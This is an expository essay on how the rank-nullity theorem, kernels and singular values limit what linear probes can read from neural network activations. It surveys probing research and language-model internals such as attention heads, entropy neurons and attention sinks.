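# Kernel, Image and Rank-Nullity as Limits on What Linear Probes Can Recover from a Learned Representation

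## Kernels, images and probes

A neural network turns its input into a new list of numbers at each layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one list, which researchers fit to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is a question or whether a photograph shows a lion. They use probes to find out what a network represents and at which layer. The rank-nullity theorem is a standard result of linear algebra about how much a linear map must discard. Because a network may well represent more properties than a layer has numbers, the theorem seems to limit what probes can recover. Whether it does depends on which map the theorem applies to and which inputs occur in practice.

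### Linear maps and their kernels

A linear map takes a vector of n numbers to a vector of m numbers and has two properties. The output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs, and scaling an input scales its output by the same factor. Every such map is multiplication by a matrix A with m rows and n columns. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, with weights from one row of A.

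The image of A is the set of all its outputs, and the rank is the dimension of the image. The kernel is the set of vectors that A sends to zero, and the nullity is the dimension of the kernel. The kernel is also called the null space, and is unrelated to the "kernels" of kernel methods in machine learning.

A linear map A gives two inputs x and x′ the same output exactly when their difference x − x′ lies in its kernel, because Ax = Ax′ is equivalent to A(x − x′) = 0. If the kernel contains only the zero vector, different inputs always have different outputs.

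The rank-nullity theorem fixes the size of the kernel once the rank is known. For a matrix with n columns,

rank(A) + nullity(A) = n.

To see why, we can start with a basis of the kernel and add vectors to form a basis of the whole input space. The map sends the kernel vectors to zero, so the outputs of the added vectors span the image. These outputs are also independent, because any nonzero combination of the added vectors that mapped to zero would lie in the kernel, and would then be a combination of the kernel vectors, which is impossible in a basis. The number of added vectors is therefore the rank. A matrix with m rows has rank at most m, so a map from n dimensions to m has a kernel of at least n − m dimensions.

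The matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) sends (x, y, z) to (x + z, y + z). Its rank is 2, so its nullity is 3 − 2 = 1. Solving x + z = 0 and y + z = 0 shows that the kernel consists of all multiples of (1, 1, −1). The inputs (2, 3, 1) and (3, 4, 0) differ by (1, 1, −1), so both map to (3, 4) and cannot be told apart from the output alone.

Only the part of the input that lies in the row space, the set of all weighted sums of the matrix's rows, affects the output. A vector is in the kernel when its product with every row is zero, so the kernel and the row space are perpendicular, and any input is the sum of one piece from each. The inputs (2, 3, 1) and (3, 4, 0) have the same row-space piece, (2/3, 5/3, 7/3). They differ only in their kernel pieces, which the matrix maps to zero.

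### When the inputs do not fill the space

The rank-nullity theorem counts the dimensions of the whole input space, but real inputs often occupy only a small part of it. In that case, even a map with a large kernel may send different inputs to different outputs. Let S be the set of inputs that can occur. The map sends distinct members of S to distinct outputs exactly when no nonzero difference between two members of S lies in the kernel. The proof is the same subtraction as before, restricted to S. *On the existence of optimal multi-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023) gives this proof for inverse problems, where the task is to reconstruct a signal from incomplete measurements.

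Suppose that the only possible inputs to the three-to-two matrix are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their outputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are all different even though the kernel is still one-dimensional. If (1, 1, 0) is also possible, it gives the same output as (0, 0, 1), namely (1, 1), because the difference between the two inputs is in the kernel. Whether distinct inputs share an output depends on whether any two of them differ by a kernel vector, which the kernel's dimension alone does not determine. Inputs with only a few nonzero coordinates are another set that can have distinct outputs despite a nonzero kernel, and they are important for nonlinear probes.

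Language models contain a much larger example. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, works on tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. In the notation of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a token enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's own position and 0 everywhere else. An embedding matrix with one column per token then maps it to a shorter vector. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, so its embedding matrix has rank at most 768. The kernel therefore has at least 50,257 − 768 = 49,489 dimensions, more than 98% of the dimensions of the input space.

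The embedding can still give every token a different vector. Multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so the difference of two one-hot vectors lies in the kernel only if their columns are identical. The 49,489-dimensional kernel consists of weighted mixtures of tokens whose vectors cancel, and no text puts such a mixture into a single position.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues report an experiment that indirectly settles whether GPT-2 has two identical columns. They appended every token in the vocabulary to each of ten prompts and compared the vectors that the model computed at the last position. For GPT-2, this meant comparing about 1.26 billion pairs of tokens per prompt, and no two tokens produced the same vector after the same prompt. Two tokens with the same embedding vector would have done so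 after every prompt, so GPT-2's token vectors are all distinct.

### Directions that almost vanish

A matrix can shrink a direction almost to zero without sending it exactly to zero, so the kernel doesn't fully describe what the matrix suppresses. Singular values measure this shrinking. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by a fixed factor, and these factors are its singular values. In the three-to-two example, they are √3 along (1, 1, 2), 1 along (1, −1, 0), and 0 along the kernel direction (1, 1, −1). The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

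Adding a third row, (0, 0, 0.001), to the example matrix raises the rank to 3 and shrinks the kernel to the zero vector, so in exact arithmetic every input has its own output. But the inputs (2, 3, 1) and (3, 4, 0) now give (3, 4, 0.001) and (3, 4, 0). The smallest singular value is about 0.0006, and rounding error or noise of ordinary size would hide the difference. The directions with very small singular values make up the effective kernel. The cutoff for "very small" depends on the noise level and the precision needed, so the effective kernel has no single correct dimension.

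Trained networks have effective kernels in places where rank-nullity does not require a kernel. GPT-2's unembedding matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token, and a map into a larger space can have no kernel beyond zero. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, computed the singular values of this matrix and found a sharp drop to near zero around the 755th of the 768. About a dozen directions in the model's final vector therefore have almost no direct effect on the scores. This result, along with the embedding matrix's huge kernel and lack of merged tokens, is a reason not to infer information loss from a matrix's shape.

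### Activations and probes

An activation here is the vector of d numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input. Today's language models are mostly transformers, and their activations are usually taken from the residual stream, which has one vector at each token position. Elhage and colleagues describe this vector at a given depth as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The addition is linear, but each layer's output is in general a nonlinear function of what came before, so the map from input to activation is not linear.

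The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They took a network that classifies images, kept its weights fixed, and fitted a separate classifier to the activation h at each layer. The classifier computes Wh + b, a weighted sum plus a constant for every class, and converts the results into probabilities. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, because a probe measures the activation without influencing it. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so every local optimum is a global optimum.

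Researchers used probing slightly before it had that name. In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, Belinkov traces it to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, w·h + b, and may compare the result with a threshold to give a yes or no. Any probe without this form is nonlinear, such as a quadratic function of the coordinates or a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a type of neural network.

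Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. A linear probe misclassified about 8% of test images when given the raw pixels, but 2% when given the activations of the random layers. Random layers cannot add information about which digit an image shows, so the pixels already contained information that a linear probe could not fully use. A purely linear layer cannot give a linear probe any new function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums of the pixels is itself a weighted sum of the pixels. The improvement therefore has to come from the network's nonlinear steps, and the largest drop in error did come at the first of them.

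Alain and Bengio's better-known result comes from ResNet-50, a much deeper network trained on the ImageNet photographs. The error of their probes fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. But to limit the size of the probes, they first pooled each channel of the activation into one number, which reduced the input from 150,528 numbers to 3. If the pooling was an average, it was itself a linear map with a kernel of 150,525 dimensions, and some of the error in the early layers came from the pooling rather than the network.

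### Encoder and readout

Every probing experiment involves two maps, and it is easy to attribute information lost in one to the other. The encoder maps the input to the activation. The probe is a readout, which maps the activation to an estimate of some hidden variable, a property of the input or of the model's processing.

The three-to-two matrix can serve as either the encoder or the readout. Suppose first that it is the encoder and that the hidden variable is the third input coordinate. The inputs (2, 3, 1) and (3, 4, 0) then produce the same activation, (3, 4), although the hidden variable is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. No readout, however complex, can be right about both. Now suppose that the activation is the full three-number vector and the matrix is the readout. The matrix still gives the same output for both vectors, but the activation retains all three coordinates, so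 a different linear readout can recover the correct values, 1 and 0, by copying the third coordinate.

The first case is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory, which Alain and Bengio took as their starting point. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. No readout that uses only the activation can therefore recover information lost in the encoder, but if one readout discards information that is in the activation, another may still recover it. For example, a single linear probe on GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream has rank 1, so it ignores a 767-dimensional subspace, but another probe can ignore a different one. A linear probe can also fail for a reason unrelated to kernels, when the hidden variable depends nonlinearly on the activation.

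Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make the same separation for language models in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They split the common hypothesis that models represent features "linearly" into two claims. Linear representation restricts the encoder f, which maps a text to its activation. The activation must equal Az, where z lists the values of m features of the text and A is a d × m matrix. Linear accessibility restricts the probe g, which must be a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Researchers have often treated the two claims as equivalent, although each restricts only one of the maps.

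Rank-nullity applies most directly to the matrix A. When there are more features (m) than dimensions (d), A has a kernel of at least m − d dimensions, so no readout can recover every possible list of feature values. If the features are not represented linearly, there is no such matrix, and one has to study directly which inputs the encoder maps to the same activation. Nikolaou and colleagues did this for transformers that predict the next token, treating the encoder as a map from whole prompts to the activation at the last position. They proved that if the network's components are suitably smooth functions, then under standard random initialisation and gradient training, two different prompts receive different activations with probability one, however few dimensions the activations have. The proof does not show how complex a readout must be to use these differences.

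Let f be an encoder with d-dimensional activations, S the set of inputs that occur, and z a hidden variable. A linear probe with weights w and bias b recovers z on S to within an error ε if |w·f(x) + b − z(x)| < ε for every x in S. For which f, S and z does such a probe exist? When none exists, is the cause a kernel whose size is determined by rank-nullity, or the restriction to weighted sums, which a nonlinear probe would not have?

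## What rank-nullity proves about a linear readout

Rank-nullity puts a strict limit on linear probes under four assumptions. The encoder is linear, so it multiplies an input x of n numbers by a matrix W to produce an activation h = Wx of d numbers. The readout is also linear. The inputs fill the whole n-dimensional space, and recovery means getting the exact real value for every input. Real networks rarely meet all four assumptions, but a weaker limit holds without exact recovery, even if the encoder is also nonlinear, and it applies to probes on real networks.

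### Exact recovery

Suppose the hidden variable is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, c·x, where the vector c lists the weights. A linear probe can recover c·x from Wx if and only if c is perpendicular to the kernel of W.

For the "only if" part, suppose that some probe gives w·Wx + b = c·x for every x. Setting x = 0 shows that b = 0. For any vector k in the kernel, Wk = 0, so setting x = k gives c·k = 0. For the "if" part, suppose that c is perpendicular to the kernel. Then c lies in the row space, so it is a weighted sum of the rows of W, and a probe on Wx with those weights and b = 0 outputs c·x.

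The recoverable sums therefore correspond to the vectors in the row space, whose dimension is the rank of W. At most d of these sums are linearly independent.

In the three-to-two example, h = (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃) and the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). The sum x₁ + x₃ has weights (1, 0, 1), whose dot product with (1, 1, −1) is 0, and it is the first activation coordinate. The difference x₁ − x₂ has weights (1, −1, 0), whose dot product with (1, 1, −1) is also 0, and a probe can compute it by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. But x₁ alone has weights (1, 0, 0), whose dot product with (1, 1, −1) is 1, so no probe can recover it.

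If every vector in the input space is a possible input, a nonlinear readout recovers no more weighted sums than a linear one, because inputs that differ by a kernel vector have the same activation. A nonlinear readout can recover more when fewer inputs are possible. Suppose the only possible inputs are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have the activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). These activations are all different, and the quadratic readout h₁(1 − h₂) equals x₁ on all four inputs, but no linear probe does. Any linear probe's outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas the values of x₁ add up to 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

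For linear probes, the proof still holds when the inputs don't fill the space, as long as the differences between inputs span it. A probe that is correct on every input is also correct about every difference between two inputs, and therefore about every weighted sum of those differences. If we remove (0, 0, 0) from the list, the differences span only a plane, and the linear probe 1 − h₂ recovers x₁ on the three remaining inputs.

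### Recovery with error

A probe that cannot recover x₁ exactly may still predict it fairly well. The usual measure is R², the share of a variable's variance that the probe predicts, calculated as 1 − (mean squared error / variance). An R² of 1 means exact recovery, and an R² of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the mean.

Suppose the input coordinates are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of two weighted sums of them is the dot product of the weight vectors, so sums with perpendicular weights are uncorrelated. The input x is the sum of a row-space piece and a kernel piece. A linear probe can compute every coordinate of the row-space piece exactly. The kernel piece is uncorrelated with every activation coordinate, so the best linear prediction of it is 0. The best linear estimate of xᵢ is therefore the i-th coordinate of the row-space piece,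 and its R² is the squared length of the i-th unit vector's projection onto the row space.

To add these up, take perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, qᵣ that span the row space, where r is the rank. The squared length of the i-th projection is the sum of the squares of the i-th entries of q₁, …, qᵣ. Summing over all n coordinates gives the total squared length of the r vectors, and each has length 1. So

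R²₁ + R²₂ + … + R²ₙ = rank(W) ≤ d.

In the example, the kernel's unit vector is (1, 1, −1)/√3, and the square of each entry is 1/3. Each input coordinate therefore loses a third of its variance, so a linear probe can't recover it exactly but can predict it with an R² of 2/3. The three R² values sum to 2. The best linear estimate of x₁ is (2h₁ − h₂)/3.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a version of this sum to interpretability research. It defines the "capacity" of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that the encoder gives it, and proves that the capacities add up to at most d. Its main definition is the squared correlation between xᵢ and the estimate from a probe whose weights are column i of W. This is often not the best probe. In the three-to-two example it gives 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3, which total only 5/3. An appendix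 gives an alternative definition whose total always equals the rank. It suggests, without working through the algebra, that this definition corresponds to the best linear readout, which the derivation above confirms.

### When the variances differ

The sum of R² values counts every input coordinate equally, but coordinates with a large variance matter more when the aim is to minimize the total squared error in reconstructing the whole input. Multiplying a coordinate by a nonzero factor and dividing the matching column of W by the same factor leaves the activation and the R² values unchanged. The R² values of uncorrelated coordinates therefore still add up to the rank when the variances differ, but the total variance explained is σ₁²R²₁ + … + σₙ²R²ₙ, where σᵢ² is the variance of xᵢ.

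Each R² is at most 1 and the R² values sum to at most d, so this expression is largest when the d coordinates with the largest variances have R² = 1 and the rest have R² = 0. With four coordinates of variance 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a two-dimensional activation, a linear readout can explain at most (4 + 3)/10, or 70%, of the total variance. If the encoder keeps the last two coordinates instead, it has the same rank, but the best linear readout explains only 30%. If every coordinate has an R² of 1/2, the readout explains 50%.

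When the input coordinates are correlated, the same argument applies to the principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. Their variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The sum of the d largest eigenvalues, divided by the sum of all of them, is the principal-components bound, the largest share of variance that a linear readout can reconstruct from d numbers.

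Training can reach the bound. A linear autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it linearly. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates the well-known result that, when the input is compressed to a single number, the weights with the lowest error point along the leading principal component for any input distribution.

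### Nonlinear encoders

Rank-nullity does not apply to a nonlinear encoder, but the readout is still linear. The d activation coordinates are functions of the input, h₁(x), …, h_d(x), and a linear probe can only output a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The functions that linear probes can recover exactly therefore form a space of at most d + 1 dimensions, including one for the constants.

This limit applies even when the activation preserves all the information in the input. Suppose the input is a single number u and the activation is (u, u²). The activation determines u and therefore every function of u, but linear probes can output only functions of the form a + bu + cu². They cannot output u³, which a nonlinear probe could compute by cubing the first coordinate.

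A similar limit on R² still holds for any encoder. For any set of mutually uncorrelated hidden variables, the R² values of their best linear probes add up to at most d.

The proof treats variables as vectors. First subtract the mean from every variable and every activation coordinate, which the probe's constant allows. Let the covariance play the role of the dot product, so that a variable's length is its standard deviation and uncorrelated variables are perpendicular. Scale the hidden variables z₁, z₂, … to variance 1. From the activation coordinates, form uncorrelated combinations q₁, …, qᵣ, also with variance 1, that span the same space, so r is at most d. The best linear probe for zⱼ is the projection of zⱼ onto this space, and its R² is

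R²ⱼ = cov(q₁, zⱼ)² + … + cov(qᵣ, zⱼ)².

By Bessel's inequality, the squared covariances of any one combination qᵢ with all the hidden variables add up to at most 1. This is because subtracting from qᵢ its projection onto each zⱼ leaves a remainder whose variance is 1 minus that total, and a variance cannot be negative. There are r combinations, so the R² values of all the hidden variables add up to at most r, and hence to at most d.

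The condition that the variables are uncorrelated is essential. In the example with activation (u, u²), let u be uniform between −1 and 1. Linear probes recover u and u² with an R² of 1, and predict u³ with an R² of 0.84, because u³ is strongly correlated with u. The three values add up to 2.84, which is more than d = 2. Replacing u³ with (5u³ − 3u)/2, which is uncorrelated with both u and u², gives an R² of 0 and brings the total back to 2.

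For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, this limit on total R² allows 4,096 uncorrelated variables with an R² of 1, or 40,960 with an average R² of 0.1. The principal-components bound also still holds, because its proof used only the limits of 1 on each R² and d on their total. This explains why, as *Auto-associative models, nonlinear Principal component analysis, manifolds and projection pursuit* (2011) reports, an autoencoder with one hidden layer approximates the data no better with nonlinear units than with linear ones, which amount to principal component analysis.

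The budget theorem comes from reservoir computing, a field in which researchers leave a complicated dynamical system as it is and train only a linear readout of its state. The R² of the best linear readout is called capacity. *Information Processing Capacity of Stationary Physical Systems* (Ramachandran and Massar, 2026) proves the theorem for systems without memory, which include an ordinary network layer. It also shows that the total capacity over a complete set of uncorrelated target functions is exactly the number of linearly independent readouts. The budget is therefore always used in full, though not necessarily on functions that anyone would think to probe for. Noise in the readouts uses some of the budget, so the total over functions of the input is strictly smaller.

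Their version has no separate constant in the readout, so the constant function is one of the targets and can use part of the budget. *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels* (2026) includes the constant and assumes zero-mean states, as the proof above does. *Innovation Capacity of Dynamical Learning Systems* (2026) equates the dimension of the readout space with the rank of the state's covariance matrix. A network's budget is therefore smaller than d if its activations vary in fewer than d dimensions.

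These statements all concern the true R² over the whole distribution of inputs. An R² computed on the same examples used to fit the probe is too high on average, and can seem to break the bound. Ramachandran and Massar show that if there are no more examples than activation coordinates, and the activations are linearly independent, the fitted R² is 1 for any target. With more examples, the excess shrinks in inverse proportion to their number. For a target that is independent of the activation, the excess is about d/N, where d is the number of coordinates and N is the number of examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 100,000 examples, a linear probe would appear to predict about 4% of the variance of pure noise. Evaluating the probe on new examples avoids this bias.

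### What the budget leaves open

The budget limits the total R² across all features, so it does not determine whether a linear probe can read a particular one. If an encoder compresses a million uncorrelated features to 4,096 numbers, linear probes can recover them with an average R² of at most about 0.004, but the encoder can still copy any one feature into its own coordinate. Whether any linear probe can read a particular variable depends on that variable's covariance with the activation.

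The budget also does not determine which variables are readable. Scherlis and colleagues proved that for any list of n capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to d, there is a linear encoder that produces it. In the three-to-two case, an encoder that outputs (x₁, x₂) and the example matrix both have a one-dimensional kernel, but the first gives R² values of 1, 1 and 0, while the second gives 2/3 for each variable.

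How a network divides its dimensions among features depends on training. Scherlis and colleagues solved for the optimal division in a small model that learns a weighted sum of squared features, where the weights set each feature's importance. At the optimum, the most important features each get a whole dimension and the least important get nothing. Whether any features in between share dimensions depends on the kurtosis of their values, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. If the kurtosis is 3 (the value for a normal distribution) or lower, no features share, and the d most important features each get one of the d dimensions. If each feature is active 10% of the time, with uniformly distributed values, the kurtosis is 18. A feature then gets part of a dimension if its importance is below the cutoff for a whole dimension but above about 1/8.5 of that cutoff.

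It can also be unclear what counts as one variable. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that searches for functions of a place's coordinates that can be linearly predicted from a trained model's activations. For places in the United States, three such functions were much more predictable than the rest. But the analysis kept 32, and after a rotation that made them sparser, many picked out individual states. "Location" can therefore take up many of the available dimensions, with some functions much more predictable than others.

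When researchers probe for only a few variables, the cap on total R² rarely limits them. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs that depended on just two hidden variables and passed them through networks with random, untrained weights. At a width of about 100, linear probes already recovered both variables almost perfectly. Two variables can add at most 2 to a total R² capped at about 100, so there was ample room, and the high R² was not evidence that the network had learned anything.

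### Does a single direction miss the other dimensions?

A linear probe on a d-dimensional activation h has a kernel of d − 1 dimensions. These are dimensions of the activation, not of the variable the probe targets, which is a single number. If w·h + b equals that variable for every input, the probe recovers it completely, and moving the activation along the kernel leaves the variable unchanged.

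The conclusion is wrong even when the probe is imperfect. The best linear probe already uses all d coordinates, and its remaining error is uncorrelated with each coordinate and with every linear combination of them, including those in the kernel, so adding a second direction cannot improve a linear prediction of the same number. A second direction could help a nonlinear probe, which can also use products and other functions of the coordinates.

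The kernel may well contain other functions of the same variable. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, two hidden variables completely determine the activation. At a width of 1,024, about 20% of the activation's variance was a linear function of these variables in the random network, compared with 78% in a trained network and 99% in one trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Linear probes recovered the variables almost perfectly in all three networks. Most of the variance in the random network therefore came from nonlinear functions of the two variables, which the probes did not use. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that this unused part still matters for how well a representation generalises to new conditions, which is a separate question from whether the two variables are readable.

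When the roles are reversed and r hidden variables linearly predict the activation, they explain at most the share of the activation's variance that lies in its r leading principal components. A linear readout can therefore recover a single number perfectly even if that number accounts for very little of the activation.

Some variables need more than one direction, and the number depends on the variable rather than on d. A variable with V possible values, such as a digit, has an average activation for each value. Subtracting the overall average from each leaves V vectors whose weighted sum is zero, so they span at most V − 1 dimensions. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used such averages to locate 108 properties of two-digit sums and products, such as carries and answer digits, in three language models with 4,096-dimensional activations. The median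 property occupied nine directions, which is the maximum for a digit from 0 to 9. A readout of such a digit can ignore the other 4,087 orthogonal dimensions without losing any difference between the digit's averages.

These subspaces overlap, so we cannot simply add up their dimensions and compare the total with the number available. Kumar and colleagues found that 78% to 91% of property pairs were more closely aligned than expected by chance. This is unsurprising for arithmetic, where the answer's last digit and the carry both depend on the same input digits.

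### Restricting the rank of a probe

One can also measure how many dimensions a variable needs by limiting how many the probe can use. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) probed ELMo and BERT, early language models whose activations have 1,024 and 768 dimensions. They trained a linear projection to k dimensions together with a small neural network that predicted a label from the k numbers. They looked for the smallest k at which accuracy was within five percentage points of the best.

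Depending on the layer, predicting a word's part of speech (45 possible tags) needed 4 to 10 dimensions, predicting the type of grammatical link between two words needed 3 to 6, and predicting which words were linked needed 11 to 21. As a control, Hernandez and Andreas assigned arbitrary tags to words. The control for part of speech needed 26 to 256 dimensions, so the low numbers for grammar did not simply reflect activations that vary in only a few directions. The control for which words were linked, however, needed about as few dimensions as the real task.

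Exact linear recovery would require a higher rank than these. A linear readout that outputs 1 for the correct tag and 0 for every other tag needs 44 directions, because the 45 outputs always add up to 1. The probe in the study was nonlinear after the projection, and it only had to give the correct tag the highest score. The weaker scoring requirement accounts for much of the reduction in rank. When Hernandez and Andreas replaced the small network with a linear classifier, accuracy on one ELMo layer was 97% at full rank and still 94% at rank 5.

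Later work has applied the same idea to other variables, sometimes describing the result confusingly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that the signal for whether a language model's answer is correct occupies 2 to 8 dimensions, and contrasts this with a single direction in the full activation. But it also reports that a hyperplane within this small subspace separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Projecting linearly and then applying a hyperplane is equivalent to comparing one weighted sum of the original coordinates with a threshold, so a single direction in the full activation is enough for that separation.

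A low-rank readout can still depend on many neurons. Hernandez and Andreas also removed BERT's activation coordinates one at a time, each time choosing the one that mattered least. They could cut the 768 coordinates to 512 without a significant loss in part-of-speech accuracy, although a different order of removal might have left fewer. The 4 to 10 useful directions were mixtures of many coordinates.

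Finally, they tested what information remains in the kernel of such a projection. They found three dimensions that distinguish verb forms, such as singular and plural, and removed them from BERT's last layer, leaving only the part of the activation in the projection's kernel. BERT became worse at choosing a verb that agreed with its subject, but its choice of nouns to agree with verbs was largely unaffected. The probability it gave to verbs where a verb belonged fell only from 54% to 50%.

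## What trained networks discard

A network's own components also process activations, mostly by multiplying them by matrices, and many of these matrices have large kernels. The network as a whole may still keep the information that one matrix discards, because several components take the same activation as input, and each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation instead of replacing it.

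### Attention heads

An attention head moves information between token positions. It multiplies the activation at each position by three matrices. The query and key matrices produce vectors whose dot products determine how much weight each position gives to the earlier ones. The value matrix produces the vectors that the head averages using those weights. Each matrix has d_head rows and d columns, where d_head is the width of the head and d is the width of the activation, so its rank is at most d_head and its kernel has at least d − d_head dimensions. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768 and d_head is 64, so each matrix sends a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero.

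An attention head's output matrix maps the weighted average of its value vectors back to d dimensions. The product of the output and value matrices is d × d, but its rank is at most d_head, the dimension of the head, so the head can only copy from and write to a small subspace, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out. The attention weights depend on the activations only through a matrix M (in the notation of *SVD-Attention*, 2026), which combines the query and key matrices and also has rank at most d_head.

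A direction in the kernel of one head's value matrix can still be read by another head. GPT-2 has 12 heads of width 64 per layer, and 12 × 64 = 768, the dimension of its activations, so no direction has to be in the kernel of all twelve value matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that heads which copy from the previous token use largely separate subspaces, possibly because together they can then carry more information than one head could. In some models, however, some directions must be in the kernel of every head's value matrix. Llama 2 70B has 8,192-dimensional activations and 64 heads of width 128 per layer, but the heads share only 8 value matrices. These have 8 × 128 = 1,024 rows in total, so their kernels have at least 7,168 dimensions in common.

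Directions that a layer does not respond to stay in the residual stream. A simplified linear layer that maps h to h + Bh leaves a vector k unchanged exactly when Bk = 0, which means that k is in the kernel of B. To erase k, the layer would have to add −k, so Bk would have to equal −k.

### Entropy neurons

GPT-2's unembedding matrix shrinks about a dozen directions almost to zero, although rank-nullity does not require it to have a kernel. Stolfo and colleagues found this effective kernel while studying entropy neurons, a small group of neurons in the last layer's MLP. Each neuron in the MLP adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Entropy neurons have long vectors, yet these barely change any token's score relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so it would probably have shrunk these vectors if they had no use.

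Entropy neurons affect the output through LayerNorm, a normalization step before the unembedding that subtracts the mean of the activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. These neurons write almost entirely into the effective kernel of the unembedding matrix. This raises the standard deviation, so LayerNorm shrinks the rest of the activation and all the token scores. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which give the first a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores become 1 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to 73%, though it is still the more likely of the two.

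To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's value with its average and measured the change in the model's loss (its average prediction error). They then repeated the measurement while keeping LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. This made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in several other models, the largest of which was Llama 2 7B.

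*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a further causal check in which replacing LayerNorm with a linear function completely disabled GPT-2 Medium's entropy neurons. The replacement required fine-tuning, which by itself also weakened the neurons somewhat.

Removing entropy neurons occasionally changes which token a model outputs. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models prompts that contradicted what they had learned, such as a statement that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, followed by the same sentence with the last word missing. Phi-1.5 normally completed it with "English", but when the entropy neurons were fixed at their average values, its completion changed to "Japanese". Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had relied on its training, 0.4% switched to the answer in the prompt, compared with 0.2% when the researchers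 removed random neurons instead. Because dividing all the scores by the same number cannot change which one is highest, the switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects or from constants the model adds after dividing.

### Dark signals

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) tested what happens when a model loses the directions to which its unembedding matrix is least sensitive. Llama 2 13B has 5,120-dimensional activations. Cancedda ranked 5,120 perpendicular directions by the singular values of the unembedding matrix, divided them into 20 equal bands, and called the band with the smallest singular values "dark". Cancedda then filtered the output of one early MLP, adding the bands back from the largest singular values to the smallest. The loss stayed high until the dark band was restored, so the dark directions contained more than noise.

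A head's attention weights always add up to 1, even when there is nothing useful to copy, and trained models often put the excess weight on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. In Llama 2 13B, the early MLP adds a very large vector to the first token's activation, and this vector attracts the excess attention. It lies almost entirely in the dark band, the directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks most, so copying from it has little effect on the token scores.

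To confirm this, Cancedda swapped the filtered components between texts instead of deleting them. The first token is the same in every text, so the swap changed every activation except that token's. Restoring the dark band then no longer caused a sudden drop in the loss. When Cancedda filtered only the first token, the drop reappeared.

When the dark band was kept, removing the five bands just above it after layer 12, a quarter of all directions, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, even though those bands affect the token scores more strongly. A direction's singular value in the unembedding matrix is therefore a poor guide to its importance, because the direction may strongly affect the output of other matrices in the network.

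### Massive activations

Some coordinates of the residual stream reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual and keep them through most of the network. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, asked why later layers do not cancel these massive activations. They measured how strongly each matrix responds to each coordinate. If gₖ is the squared length of column k of a matrix, and ḡ is the average over all columns, their erasure score for coordinate k is

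1 / (1 + gₖ/ḡ).

A column of average squared length scores 0.5. A column of zeros, which puts the coordinate in the kernel, scores 1.

In a Llama model with 1.28 billion parameters, ten coordinates became massive, with values of up to about 2,270. Their median score was 0.75 for the value matrices, 0.65 for the query matrices and 0.63 for the MLP matrices that read the residual stream. It was about 0.5 for the matrices that write to the residual stream. Layers therefore respond less to massive coordinates than to others, but continue to add to them.

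Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this "read-blindness", which is too strong a term for these scores. A score of 0.75 means that gₖ is a third of the average, so the column is still about 58% as long as one of average squared length. They also used each coordinate's highest score across all layers. The massive coordinates are not in the kernel, and a value in the thousands can have a large effect even when it multiplies a shorter column.

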